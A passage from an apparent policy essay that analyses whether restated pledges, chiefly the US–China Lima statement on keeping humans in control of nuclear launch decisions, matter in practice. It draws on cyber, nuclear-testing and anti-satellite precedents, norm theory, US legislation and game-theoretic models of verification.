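Accusations of broken promises can also affect relations between countries. Schweinberger surveyed 4,181 people in the United States and China and found that American rhetoric about broken Chinese trade promises had important effects on attitudes to trade between the two. But as with domestic penalties, the effect of breaking a promise has to be separated from the effect of the policy itself. If China automated its nuclear launch decisions, American planners would respond to the danger of the system. They would also be less willing to sign the next agreement because they had been lied to, and this reluctance is the only part of the foreign penalty that the Lima statement could have created.

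### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

The pledge Obama and Xi made on 25 September 2015 against hacking to steal commercial secrets is a good real-world test, because either government could break it in secret and had a strong motive to. It barred both governments from committing or knowingly supporting such theft, but did not cover ordinary spying on governments and armed forces.

Both sides had already declared this policy. In January 2014 Obama issued a directive barring American intelligence agencies from collecting foreign business secrets to give US companies an advantage. Three days before the pledge, Xi told the *Wall Street Journal* that the Chinese government did not engage in commercial theft in any form. But in May 2014 the US Justice Department had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies and a trade union.

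In June 2016 the security company FireEye published *Red Line Drawn*, a study of 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for its government. It had counted 262 successful intrusions since early 2013, most of them in the United States, and the monthly number had fallen by about 90 per cent in two years. This decline, which defenders of the pledge often cite, began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. Reuters reported that the sharpest drop came in the summer of 2015, also before the pledge.

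Sanctions are one explanation for that timing. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that allowed the Treasury to freeze the assets of foreign hackers and of companies that profited from their work. At the end of August the *Washington Post* reported that the administration was preparing to use it against Chinese firms. Within two weeks Xi had sent his security chief, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington for talks. On this account, China cut back its hacking to avoid the sanctions it expected, and the pledge stated a decision China had already made.

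China also had its own reasons. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and fighting corruption in them, which gave officers less freedom to hack companies for private profit. At the end of 2015 he moved most military hacking units into a new Strategic Support Force. FireEye listed the reorganisation among the causes of the decline, along with public exposure and American pressure.

Some of the apparent decline may reflect better concealment. FireEye could count only the intrusions it found, and it described a change from many easily detected operations to fewer, more focused ones. Much of the hacking later passed from the armed forces to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, whose hackers were harder to catch. If concealment did improve, the pledge and the sanctions threat could have raised the penalty for getting caught while the hackers became less likely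 to be caught. Suppose the penalty rises from 40 to 60, but the chance of exposure falls from 0.5 to 0.15. The expected penalty then drops from 20 to 9, so a government that gains 10 from theft would resume stealing.

Evidence of breaches came early. In October 2015 the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government had attacked an American customer the day after the pledge, and had targeted at least seven technology and drug companies. CrowdStrike had blocked the attacks, so nobody could be certain what the hackers were after. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China was by then well outside the agreement. The next month the Justice Department charged two men with hacking technology companies on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusations.

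The 2015 pledge did strengthen one later complaint against China. When the United States announced those charges in December 2018, Britain publicly supported the Americans and said that the hacking broke promises China had made to Britain and to the Group of 20 major economies. Both promises copied the American pledge. International law does not clearly forbid economic spying, so Britain's complaint would have been weaker without them. But the United States had brought criminal charges in 2014, before any pledge existed, and it brought similar ones afterwards. Chinese commercial hacking probably did fall for a year or two, but the threat of sanctions looks like a more important cause than the pledge.

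Even so, outsiders could partly check this pledge, because commercial hackers leave traces on other people's computers and hundreds of private firms make money by finding those traces. Automating a launch decision leaves no such traces, so outsiders can't check for it in the same way.

### The moratoriums on nuclear testing

States are much better able to detect nuclear tests, and the pledges not to conduct them are older and more often repeated. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. That year all five signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans every nuclear explosion, and all five have declared moratoriums (Rusten 2026, *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing*). The treaty has never entered into force because several states whose ratification it requires, including the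 United States and China, have not ratified it. Signatories still have a legal duty not to defeat its purpose.

Governments have restated this restraint many times. The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026), a joint statement by nongovernmental groups, lists reaffirmations at the NPT conferences of 2000 and 2010 and in a 2009 Security Council resolution. On 15 September 2016, the five powers jointly declared that any nuclear test explosion would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and the Security Council recognised that declaration in resolution 2310 later that month. The declaration is among the clearest examples of a restating pledge because, as the groups say, it "gives public expression" to a duty that signatories already had.

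France had already shown that a government could openly break a moratorium and survive. It suspended testing in 1992. In June 1995 its new president, Jacques Chirac, announced a final series of eight tests, a month after the members of the NPT had agreed that nuclear powers should exercise "utmost restraint" in testing. Rioters burned the airport terminal in Tahiti, consumers in several countries boycotted French wine, and Australia and New Zealand protested for months. France stopped after six tests. China, which had never declared a moratorium, tested twice that year and provoked less anger, though Japan cut its aid. The comparison suggests that France faced a stronger reaction because it had broken a promise. But France was also testing on Pacific islands far from its mainland, which its neighbours there would have resented anyway. India and Pakistan, which had not signed the CTBT, faced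 sanctions when they tested in 1998, so a state can be punished heavily for testing even if it has not signed the treaty.

The moratoriums came under more pressure after 2020, when officials in Trump's first administration discussed a nuclear test as a way to gain leverage over Russia and China. In November 2023 Russia withdrew its ratification of the CTBT, saying it wanted parity with the United States, which had never ratified the treaty. It promised to continue its moratorium as long as Washington did. A conditional promise is easier to abandon because a government can say the other side broke the condition.

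On 29 October 2025 Trump wrote on social media that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Russia had just announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, neither of which involved a nuclear explosion. It was unclear whether Trump meant testing missiles or warheads. Lewis and Stein (2025) note in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of War does not test nuclear weapons, while the Department of Energy tests them all the time without nuclear explosions. They add that statements from the vice president and the secretary of defense did not clarify what Trump meant. Within days the energy secretary said the tests would not include nuclear explosions.

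Other governments took the order seriously. Putin told officials to develop options for resuming tests, while his spokesman said Russia would test only if the United States did. China said it would keep its moratorium and urged the United States to do the same. That autumn, 168 states voted for the annual UN resolution supporting the CTBT and the moratorium, and three abstained. Only the United States voted against it, which it had never done before. It explained in writing that several paragraphs conflicted with American policy or with a policy review under way.

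American officials then argued that other countries had broken their promises first. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said that China had secretly conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. Schneider (2026) in *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing* quotes him as explaining that Trump's order referred to Russian and Chinese tests "in violation of their respective moratoria". China called the charge an outright lie. On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, said that the United States would match its rivals' low-yield tests but would not return to the huge explosions of the 1950s. He gave no date, according to Tandon (2026) in *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*.

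The argument over the 2020 event shows how hard it can be to prove a breach even with a worldwide monitoring network. A station in Kazakhstan recorded a disturbance of about magnitude 2.75. The organisation that runs the network said it had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, and could not tell what caused them. Its instruments can identify a test only at about 500 tonnes of explosive power or more. New Paradigms Forum's *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing* reports Yeaw's estimate of 10 tons, which assumes the device exploded in close contact with hard rock. Washington says China used decoupling, exploding the device in a large underground cavity so that less of the shock reached the surrounding rock. An ideal cavity can weaken the signal by a factor of about 70, so the same tremor could have come from several hundred tons. On-site inspections could settle the matter, but the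 treaty allows them only once it is in force.

By late 2026 the United States had prepared to resume explosive nuclear testing and defended those preparations, but it had not carried out a test. In August Yeaw said that suspected Chinese tests justified the preparations (Salem, 2026, *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*). In September the Russian Foreign Ministry called Trump's order a direct threat to the moratorium (Vesti, 2026) and said that Russia was still observing its own (Moskva 24, 2026). On 30 September the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada, in an experiment it described as improving the detection of low-yield nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). A week later Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, reported that the administration was pressing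 for the United States and China to visit each other's nuclear sites. When Trump, Xi and Putin met on 19 November, a senior State Department official still had not ruled out the first full-scale American underground test since 1992, according to Croucher (2026) in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*.

Thirteen months without a test is weak evidence that the pledges restrained Trump. In its planning documents, the government has estimated that a fully instrumented underground test would take two to three years, though a crude one might take less than a year. The strongest reasons not to test also have little to do with pledges.

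| Cost to the United States of resuming explosive tests | Would it exist without the moratorium pledges? |
|---|---|
| Other countries test too, and learn more from it than the United States does | Yes |
| Protests at home and from states without nuclear weapons | Mostly, since these audiences object to testing itself |
| Breach of its duty as a signatory of the CTBT | Yes, though the 2016 declaration makes the duty harder to deny |
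| The accusation that it broke its own word | No |

The first of these probably matters most. The United States has carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests and China about 45, so China would have more to learn from new ones. Experts interviewed for *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (Losey, 2025) expected other countries to follow an American test and use the chance to catch up. Rusten adds that the secretaries of energy and defense have certified every year since 1996 that the United States has no technical need for explosive tests. These reasons not to test don't depend on the moratorium.

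The pledges did add something, and the best evidence is the effort that officials put into their excuse. DiNanno and Yeaw could have said that an informal moratorium does not bind anyone. Instead they accused Russia and China of breaking theirs and presented American testing as a response. People do not usually look for a justification unless they expect someone to demand one. But this justification required little proof. The monitoring organisation could not confirm the charge against China, and a study of satellite images by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found no conclusive evidence of an explosion, yet US officials kept making the accusation. Batool argues in *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control* that such allegations can help to normalise a return to testing whether or not they are true.

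A government that wanted to automate its nuclear decisions could use the same excuse by accusing its rival of having secretly done so already. The rival could not disprove this without opening its command system to inspectors.

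## How a stated policy becomes fixed in law, procedure and international norms

A pledge that restates existing policy may help to start or speed up norm entrenchment, the process by which a standard of conduct becomes hard to abandon because laws, routines and expectations depend on it. For example, a government that secretly automated its nuclear decisions would still need officers, engineers and lawyers to help. If their manuals forbade the change and their training had taught them to think it reckless, some would object, even if no foreign government found out.

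### How a norm takes hold

Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink gave the standard account of how international norms become established in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). They define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. A norm emerges when campaigners, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, persuade some governments to adopt it. If enough do, a cascade follows, in which other governments join mainly to look legitimate and avoid standing out. In the last stage, internalisation, ministries write the rule into their procedures, professionals learn it in training, and people stop arguing about it.

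Finnemore and Sikkink found that a norm rarely cascades, or spreads rapidly among states, before about a third of all states have adopted it. In May 1997 about 60 states supported a ban on anti-personnel landmines, and more than 120 signed a treaty that December. But some states' support matters more than others', because a norm against using a weapon achieves little if the states that have the weapon reject it.

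The norm of human control over nuclear weapons has passed the numerical threshold, since 61 per cent of UN members voted for the General Assembly resolution of December 2025. But none of those states has nuclear weapons whose control it could automate.

Pledges that restate existing policy also partly reverse the usual order, in which the norm comes before the practice. Campaigners against landmines had to change what armies did, whereas humans already made the decisions about nuclear weapons before anyone proposed a norm about it. The pledge names the existing practice and gives a reason for it. This could matter if the practice persists only because nobody has had a good alternative, since officials who have never had to defend it may give it up easily.

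Frank Schimmelfennig's *The Community Trap* (2001), a study of the European Union's expansion to the east, describes another way in which words can become binding. During the Cold War, west European governments had said that their community was open to all of Europe's democracies. This required nothing of them while Soviet power kept the eastern countries out. After 1989, several of them preferred a looser association, because new members would compete for subsidies and dilute their votes. Governments in central and eastern Europe, and their supporters inside the community, kept quoting the old promises. The reluctant members could not openly reject enlargement without discrediting principles they had long claimed to hold. They accepted it in principle in 1993, and eight formerly communist countries joined in 2004.

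Scholars call this rhetorical entrapment, meaning that others hold a state to words it once used for convenience. Andrew Moravcsik and Milada Vachudova replied in 2003 that the existing members' economic and geopolitical interests explain most of the outcome. Even if Schimmelfennig is right, entrapment works best among governments that belong to the same community and care how its other members see them. The United States and China do not share such a community. A legislature that quotes its own government's words has a better chance of holding the government to them, and some members of the US Congress have tried this on human control.

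### The dispute over the nuclear taboo

Scholars have tested these ideas most thoroughly by studying nuclear weapons, which no state has used in war since 1945. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Nina Tannenwald argues that fear of retaliation cannot fully explain this, because the United States also held back against opponents that had no nuclear weapons. She compares American decisions about Japan, Korea, Vietnam and Iraq. In 1945 officials saw the atomic bomb as a legitimate weapon. In 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that "somehow or other the tabu" on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed, which suggests that the taboo was already constraining them. By the Gulf War of 1991, Tannenwald finds, using nuclear weapons had become almost unthinkable to most American officials.

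Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino doubted that the aversion was so deeply held. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), they asked Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon in Syria and that the United States could destroy the laboratory with either conventional or nuclear missiles. The two options would kill about the same number of civilians. The nuclear strike always had a 90 per cent chance of success, while the conventional strike's chance varied.

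| Chance that a conventional strike succeeds | Share preferring the nuclear strike |
|---|---|
| 90 per cent | About 19 per cent |
| 70 per cent | About 39 per cent |
| 45 per cent | Just over half |

People who obeyed a taboo would not abandon it so readily for a better chance of success. Press and colleagues concluded that most Americans who oppose nuclear use do so because of its likely consequences, including the precedent it would set. In 2017, Sagan and Valentino reported that nearly 60 per cent of Americans approved of a nuclear strike on an Iranian city that would kill 100,000 civilians, if it would spare the United States a ground campaign that would kill 20,000 American soldiers.

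These surveys are strong evidence against a taboo among the American public, but Tannenwald's argument is mostly about officials. In a 2018 article, Reid Pauly examined records of American war games and found that the officials and experts who played them were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Some were worried about reputation or escalation, so their reluctance doesn't prove a moral taboo. Still, it suggests that a practice can influence the people who run a system more than it influences voters.

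A norm that people keep for practical reasons lasts only as long as those reasons do. In the surveys, support for nuclear restraint fell as nuclear use became more effective. Support for keeping people in charge of launch decisions might fall in the same way if machines became better at recognising a real attack.

### When a violation destroys a norm

Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn argued in 2012 that an international norm decays when some states violate it and others fail to punish them, which encourages further violations. The rule on submarine warfare decayed in this way. A 1936 protocol required submarines to bring a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship. Germany was ignoring the rule within months of the start of the Second World War. The United States, which had entered the First World War partly over such attacks, ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan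 on the day of the Pearl Harbor attack.

Open argument about a norm does not always weaken it. Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann distinguish disputes about how a norm applies from disputes about whether it is valid, which do more damage. A government that argues that its conduct falls outside a rule usually accepts the rule, and the argument may clarify and even strengthen it. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann judge a norm's robustness by what states say about it, whether they comply, whether they put it into domestic law and how others react to violations.

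American officials who justified preparations for nuclear testing by accusing China and Russia of breaking their moratoriums were arguing about how the norm against testing applies, since they did not claim that states should be free to test. Russia also argued about application when it vetoed the 2024 resolution on nuclear weapons in orbit but insisted that the ban was already law. Nuclear-armed states now argue in the same way about human control, disputing which systems it covers and what "control" means. A major power would challenge the norm itself if it argued that machines should decide because they make fewer mistakes.

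A secret violation does not weaken a norm in this way, because other governments still expect everyone to follow it. Broad and confident support for human control is therefore poor evidence that every government complies.

### Human control in American law

In April 2023 Senator Edward Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu and Don Beyer, all Democrats, and Representative Ken Buck, a Republican, introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. They presented the bill as a way to put the Pentagon's existing policy into law, which made it awkward for the Pentagon to object. This resembles Schimmelfennig's mechanism on a small scale, but Congress did not pass the bill.

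Congress adopted a weaker text the next year in its annual defence authorisation act. The provision, listed in AGORA's database of AI laws as *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, makes it US policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". These safeguards include the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The section creates no penalty and withholds no money. It also describes AI as a way to improve early warning, communications and planning.

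The dates make it hard to credit the Lima summit with this provision. Negotiators from the two chambers released the compromise bill on 7 December 2024 (Liang, 2025, *Defense Policy Bill Sets Stage for Nuclear Expansion*), three weeks after Biden and Xi met, and Biden signed it on 23 December. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) linked the section to the two presidents' position. But the campaign group Encode reported in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it had helped develop the section with staff from both chambers' armed services committees. That work most likely began before the summit. The summit may still have made it easier to keep the section in the final bill.

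| Date | American step | Before or after Lima? | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Nuclear Posture Review promises a human "in the loop" | Before | Executive policy |
| April 2023 | Members of Congress introduce the Block Nuclear Launch bill | Before | None, since Congress did not pass it |
| October 2024 | White House framework forbids removing the human from the loop | Before | Bound agencies, but a 2026 memorandum apparently rescinded it |
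| December 2024 | Congress enacts Section 1638 | After | A statement of policy without penalties |
| June 2026 | Senate committee approves a ban on AI launch decisions | After | None unless enacted |

The ban in the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence act for fiscal 2027 is the most ambitious of these. The draft, finished on 10 June 2026, would forbid the use of AI or autonomy in any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The wording largely follows a bill by two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it into the basic text. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI, so support for the nuclear ban does not depend on general hostility to military AI.

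Like the Lima statement, the ban covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to forbid AI in nuclear targeting as well, but the committee left that out. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026) records that she was among the nine senators who voted against the bill in committee, where it passed 18 to nine. Another Senate bill, S. 4113, would bar the Pentagon from using AI to "execute" a launch or detonation, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*. "Execute" could cover software that carries out a launch after a president has decided on it, which the committee's ban does not.

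An unrelated dispute then stalled the ban. In July, Senate Democrats blocked the chamber's defence bill because they opposed the war with Iran, and the House passed its own version by only 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House bill with the Senate committee's draft.

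The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026 shows how Congress can entrench a policy and how it can undo one. For nine years, beginning with fiscal 2017, each annual act repeated a rule forbidding the Air Force to deploy fewer than 400 intercontinental missiles. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* explains that the latest act moved this rule into Title 10 of the US Code, the permanent law on the armed forces. It no longer needs yearly renewal and will stay in force unless Congress votes to remove it. The rule also protected missile bases that powerful members of Congress wanted to keep, and human control has no similar constituency.

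In the same act, Congress cancelled an assurance in earlier law that the United States would rely on nuclear deterrence, not missile defence, against large attacks by China or Russia. The assurance was meant to calm fears in Beijing and Moscow. The new act closely followed an executive order by Trump (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Congress Ups Nuclear Arms Spending, Tightens Oversight*). A statement of policy in an American statute, such as Section 1638, can therefore disappear as soon as a president and a majority in Congress want something else.

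Pentagon procedure could be more durable than either, because officers work with it every day. Directive 3000.09, which the department revised in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Arms Control Today notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. The Senate draft would define it by requiring, among other things, that operators be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and that the system record how it selected its targets. Rules like these could build human control into equipment and training. A later government would then have to redesign systems and retrain people to remove it, rather than just announce a new policy.

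China appears to have published no comparable statute or directive on nuclear launch decisions. Its public commitments are the Lima statement, the white paper of November 2025 and remarks by its diplomats. No Chinese legislator has sponsored a bill quoting Xi's words. Secret military regulations may well require a human order, but foreigners cannot read them, so they cannot tell whether the Lima statement helped entrench the policy in China.

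### One sentence from Geneva to Shenzhen

The effects of repeating a promise are easier to trace when its wording has a longer history. On 21 November 1985, Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in Geneva that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Both were restating declared policy. Reagan had used the phrase in speeches since 1982, and Soviet leaders had also said that nobody could win a nuclear war.

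| Date | Who affirmed the sentence | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| November 1985 | Reagan and Gorbachev | A treaty abolishing a class of missiles in 1987, and large reductions from 1991 |
| June 2021 | Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin | Two rounds of talks on strategic stability, which Washington suspended after the invasion of Ukraine |
| January 2022 | Leaders of the five recognised nuclear powers | Russia's invasion of Ukraine 52 days later, with nuclear threats |
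| November 2026 | Xi Jinping, Putin and Donald Trump | A promised dialogue with no date |

The success in the first row probably had causes other than the sentence. Gorbachev had taken power eight months earlier and wanted to reduce the burden of military spending, and the Geneva statement also committed the two governments to speed up arms talks that were already under way. The sentence probably made it easier for Reagan to defend those talks to sceptics in his own party, since he had used the words first. That effect cannot explain why the same words led to so little in 2021 and 2022, when the two governments' interests had diverged.

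Russia's conduct in 2022 is the hardest case for the view that restating norms strengthens them. Three days after invading Ukraine, Putin ordered his nuclear forces onto a special alert. Yet that November Russia's foreign ministry said that it remained fully committed to the January statement that nobody could win a nuclear war. Less than two weeks later, Biden and Xi repeated that point in Bali and opposed the use or threat of nuclear weapons in Ukraine, according to the White House. Xi could use the old wording to criticise a partner's threats without saying anything new. Russia has not used a nuclear weapon in the war, but it had strong military and political reasons not to, and nobody can separate the effect of the words from the effect of those reasons.

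The three leaders revived the sentence in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. In the last of the four short articles of the *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026), they "reaffirmed" it and said that their countries would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The declaration does not mention human control or AI, which Trump and Xi addressed separately. It would have been a natural place to add Russia to the Lima statement, but the three governments either did not try or could not agree.

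Sceptics noted that little in the declaration was new. Croucher dismissed it as a recycled vow and pointed out that the promised dialogue has no venue or agenda. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons had expired in February, and China's arsenal had grown to more than 600 warheads. Putin conceded that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, called the summit "a historic embarrassment".

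Other reactions were more favourable. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, told Reuters that the reaffirmation was "positive", but he also wanted action on disarmament. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, who had helped to arrange the summit and could be expected to praise it, said that the leaders had established a "new paradigm" for relations among the three powers and that their officials would stay in touch.

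During Trump's first term, Russia proposed that the two countries reaffirm the 1985 sentence, and by the Russian foreign minister's account Washington would not agree. Trump has now endorsed it. This favours the declaration, because rivals can learn slightly more from his endorsement than from another signature by a habitual signatory, but it matters little compared with his order on nuclear testing.

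The history suggests that a restated sentence can remain in use for decades without limiting arsenals. It gave governments a standard to cite when one of them made threats, but they cited it only when they already wanted to object.

### The pledge not to destroy satellites

On 18 April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the earth's surface or the air. Such tests break a satellite into fragments that can stay in orbit for years and damage other spacecraft. A Russian test five months earlier had produced more than 1,500 trackable pieces and forced the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, to take shelter.

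The United States' 2022 pledge not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests restated its existing practice. It had last destroyed a satellite with a missile in February 2008, which it described as a safety measure because the satellite was failing and carried toxic fuel. The United States gave up no weapons when it made the pledge. Its missile-defence interceptors can still reach low orbits, and the pledge allows tests aimed at an empty point in space.

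In December 2022 the General Assembly called on all states to make the same commitment, by 155 votes to nine, with nine abstentions. By late 2023, 37 states had made it, including Britain, Japan and every member of the European Union. Only four countries had ever destroyed a satellite with a missile, and three of them, China, Russia and India, had not made the commitment. China and Russia voted against the resolution because it left states free to develop and deploy such weapons, and they preferred a treaty banning all weapons in space. India, which also wanted a legally binding agreement, abstained.

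The norm had cascaded by Finnemore and Sikkink's threshold. But the pledge was an extreme case of the selection effect, because apart from the United States, none of the governments that made it had ever carried out a destructive test, and few had any prospect of doing so.

No state appears to have carried out a destructive missile test in the three years after the pledge, but that is weak evidence too. Between 2007 and 2021 states destroyed four satellites with missiles, roughly one every four years. If tests came at random at that rate, three years would pass without one about 45 per cent of the time. The three states that refused the pledge also held back, so something other than the pledge, such as the danger to their own satellites, must have restrained at least those three.

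Still, the pledge has one large advantage over the Lima statement, because radars in several countries would detect the debris from a destructive test within hours and everyone could identify the country responsible. The next government to carry out such a test will have to defend it to 155 states that have voted against the practice. Before 2022, critics could complain about debris but had no specific rule to cite.

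### Committing before a capability is useful

The main argument for making such commitments early, even if they change nothing at first, is that states may not accept them later. A ban on automated launch is easy to accept while few generals want automation. If governments wait until machines outperform officers, the states with the best machines may refuse.

Suppose two governments each see a 30 per cent chance that automation will prove useful. If it does, each government will gain 20 from having it but lose 30 if its rival has it too. Without a ban, each expects 0.3 × (20 − 30), or −3. With a ban that both keep, each gets 0, so both should accept one. Now suppose that one government expects to lead for many years, so it would lose only 10 from its rival's version. Without a ban, it expects 0.3 × (20 − 10), or 3, so it refuses one.

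Justin Canfil, a political scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, reaches a similar conclusion from historical evidence in *Controlling Tomorrow*. He argues that early control appeals only to unusually far-sighted states that have reason to think their lead will be brief. He draws on data about early-control agreements since 1850 and on two little-known cases, weather weapons and systems for launching missiles from the deep sea. In the 1970s, states eventually signed treaties banning hostile weather modification and the placing of nuclear weapons on the seabed. More often, states pay to build a technology before they ban it, which the Belfer Center's notice of a seminar by Canfil describes as a puzzle.

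Canfil returned to why states wait in *The Opacity Trap* (2026). Perry World House (2026) cites that article on one obstacle to early agreements, which is that states want to keep their options open while a technology is new. A government that does not yet know what AI can do for its forces cannot tell what it would give up under a ban. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose such limits altogether and stress how much power AI could give a state.

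Perry World House considers the obstacles real but often overstated. It argues that the relevant speed for an agreement is how fast armed forces can absorb AI, and that because they absorb it slowly, an agreement reached now would apply to capabilities that will stay in flux for years. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, worry more about speed because they think leading AI companies can alter global security faster than governments can design rules. Perry World House has the better argument for nuclear command, because armed forces replace these systems over decades and test them cautiously, and no company can release a new one by itself.

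An early rule may also be wrong about the technology it governs. The Lima sentence avoids this danger because it names no technology. *Convergent Flexibility* (Canfil, 2026) argues that attempts to remove ambiguity from international law can make it harder to apply to new inventions. A detailed ban written in 2024 might have listed kinds of software that were obsolete two years later, but "human control" still applies, even if governments dispute its meaning.

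Waiting is also risky because opportunities for verified arms control may be rare. A commentary from Uppsala University (2026) argues that it needs a political moment in which rivals feel highly vulnerable but also trust each other, and that the last such moment ended after the Cold War. The commentary raises the question of whether governments can create another one for autonomous weapons instead of waiting for it. A pledge that restates existing policy does not need such a moment, because it requires no verification and little trust. States can therefore agree to it early, though an early pledge has to last longer before anyone tests it.

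On balance, there is a good case for committing early on automated launch, where neither government yet has much to lose. The case is weaker for early warning and targeting, where both already see advantages and may hope to lead. Committing early gains time, but that time is useful only if governments use it to write the promise into equipment standards, training and permanent law while few people object. Two years after Lima, the United States had a proposed ban and an undefined standard of human judgement, and China had published neither.

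## Whether easy agreements lead to harder ones

When Jake Sullivan defended the Lima statement by saying that governments need to start somewhere, he was predicting that it would make later agreements easier. If he was right, the statement could still prove valuable even though it changed nothing in 2024.

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood gave the classic account of how small steps might lead to larger ones. He thought the superpowers were stuck in an arms race partly because each interpreted everything the other did as hostile. Under his plan, which he called graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction (GRIT), one government announces a small conciliatory step, carries it out on schedule even if its rival has promised nothing, and then invites the rival to respond. If the rival reciprocates, the government takes a larger step. If the rival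 takes advantage, the government retaliates just enough to restore the balance and later tries again. Each step must leave the government able to defend itself, and the rival must be able to verify it.

President John F. Kennedy came close to trying GRIT (graduated reciprocation in tension reduction) in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and Khrushchev said he would stop producing strategic bombers. The two governments agreed on a hotline ten days after the speech, and in August they signed a treaty banning all but underground nuclear tests. Kennedy gave up little with his opening step, because the United States had recently finished a large series of tests and had plenty of data to analyse. But the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments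 only eight months earlier, and that fear might have produced the treaty without GRIT.

The Lima statement also required almost no sacrifice from either side. But Osgood's sequence begins with an action that the rival can observe, and neither Biden nor Xi took one.

### Repeated dealings

Governments that expect to deal with each other for years may cooperate even when each would gain from cheating once. Robert Axelrod made this argument famous in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a government gets 7 a year if both sides keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, 6 if both delegate to machines, and 8 if it alone delegates. If each side keeps human control until it discovers that the other has delegated, and then delegates permanently, a government that cheats gains 1 each year until its rival finds out and loses 1 every year after that.

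Whether a government gains from cheating depends on how much it cares about the future. Let *d* be the value it places on next year's payoff as a fraction of this year's, and let *n* be the number of years before others discover the cheating. The government does not gain from cheating if *dⁿ* is at least one half.

| Years before the rival discovers the breach | Lowest value of *d* at which the government keeps its word |
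|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.97 |

Even a fairly impatient government will cooperate if discovery takes a year, but if it takes 20 years, the government will cooperate only if it values next year almost as much as this one, and few elected leaders do.

Axelrod advised rivals to meet more often and to divide large bargains into small ones, so that neither side could gain more by cheating once than it would lose in future cooperation. Trump and Xi have followed the first part of this advice. They met in Beijing in May 2026, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and they expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the meetings "historic in their frequency", according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). The meetings give each government more to lose from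 a quarrel, including a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, but they don't shorten the time a government could hide an automated launch system.

An easy agreement can also serve as a trial. The economist Joel Watson showed in work published around 2000 that partners who are unsure whether to trust each other do well to start with low stakes and raise them gradually. Suppose that 80 of 100 states are reliable and that half of the other 20 openly break a small agreement in its first year. A state whose rival has kept the agreement can then be 89 per cent sure that the rival is reliable, because 80 of the 90 states that kept it are. If nobody can see a breach, all 100 states appear to have kept the agreement, and a state's confidence in its rival stays at 80 per cent. Breaches of the Lima statement would be similarly hard to see, so either government can learn very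 little from two years of apparent compliance.

### What officials learn from talking

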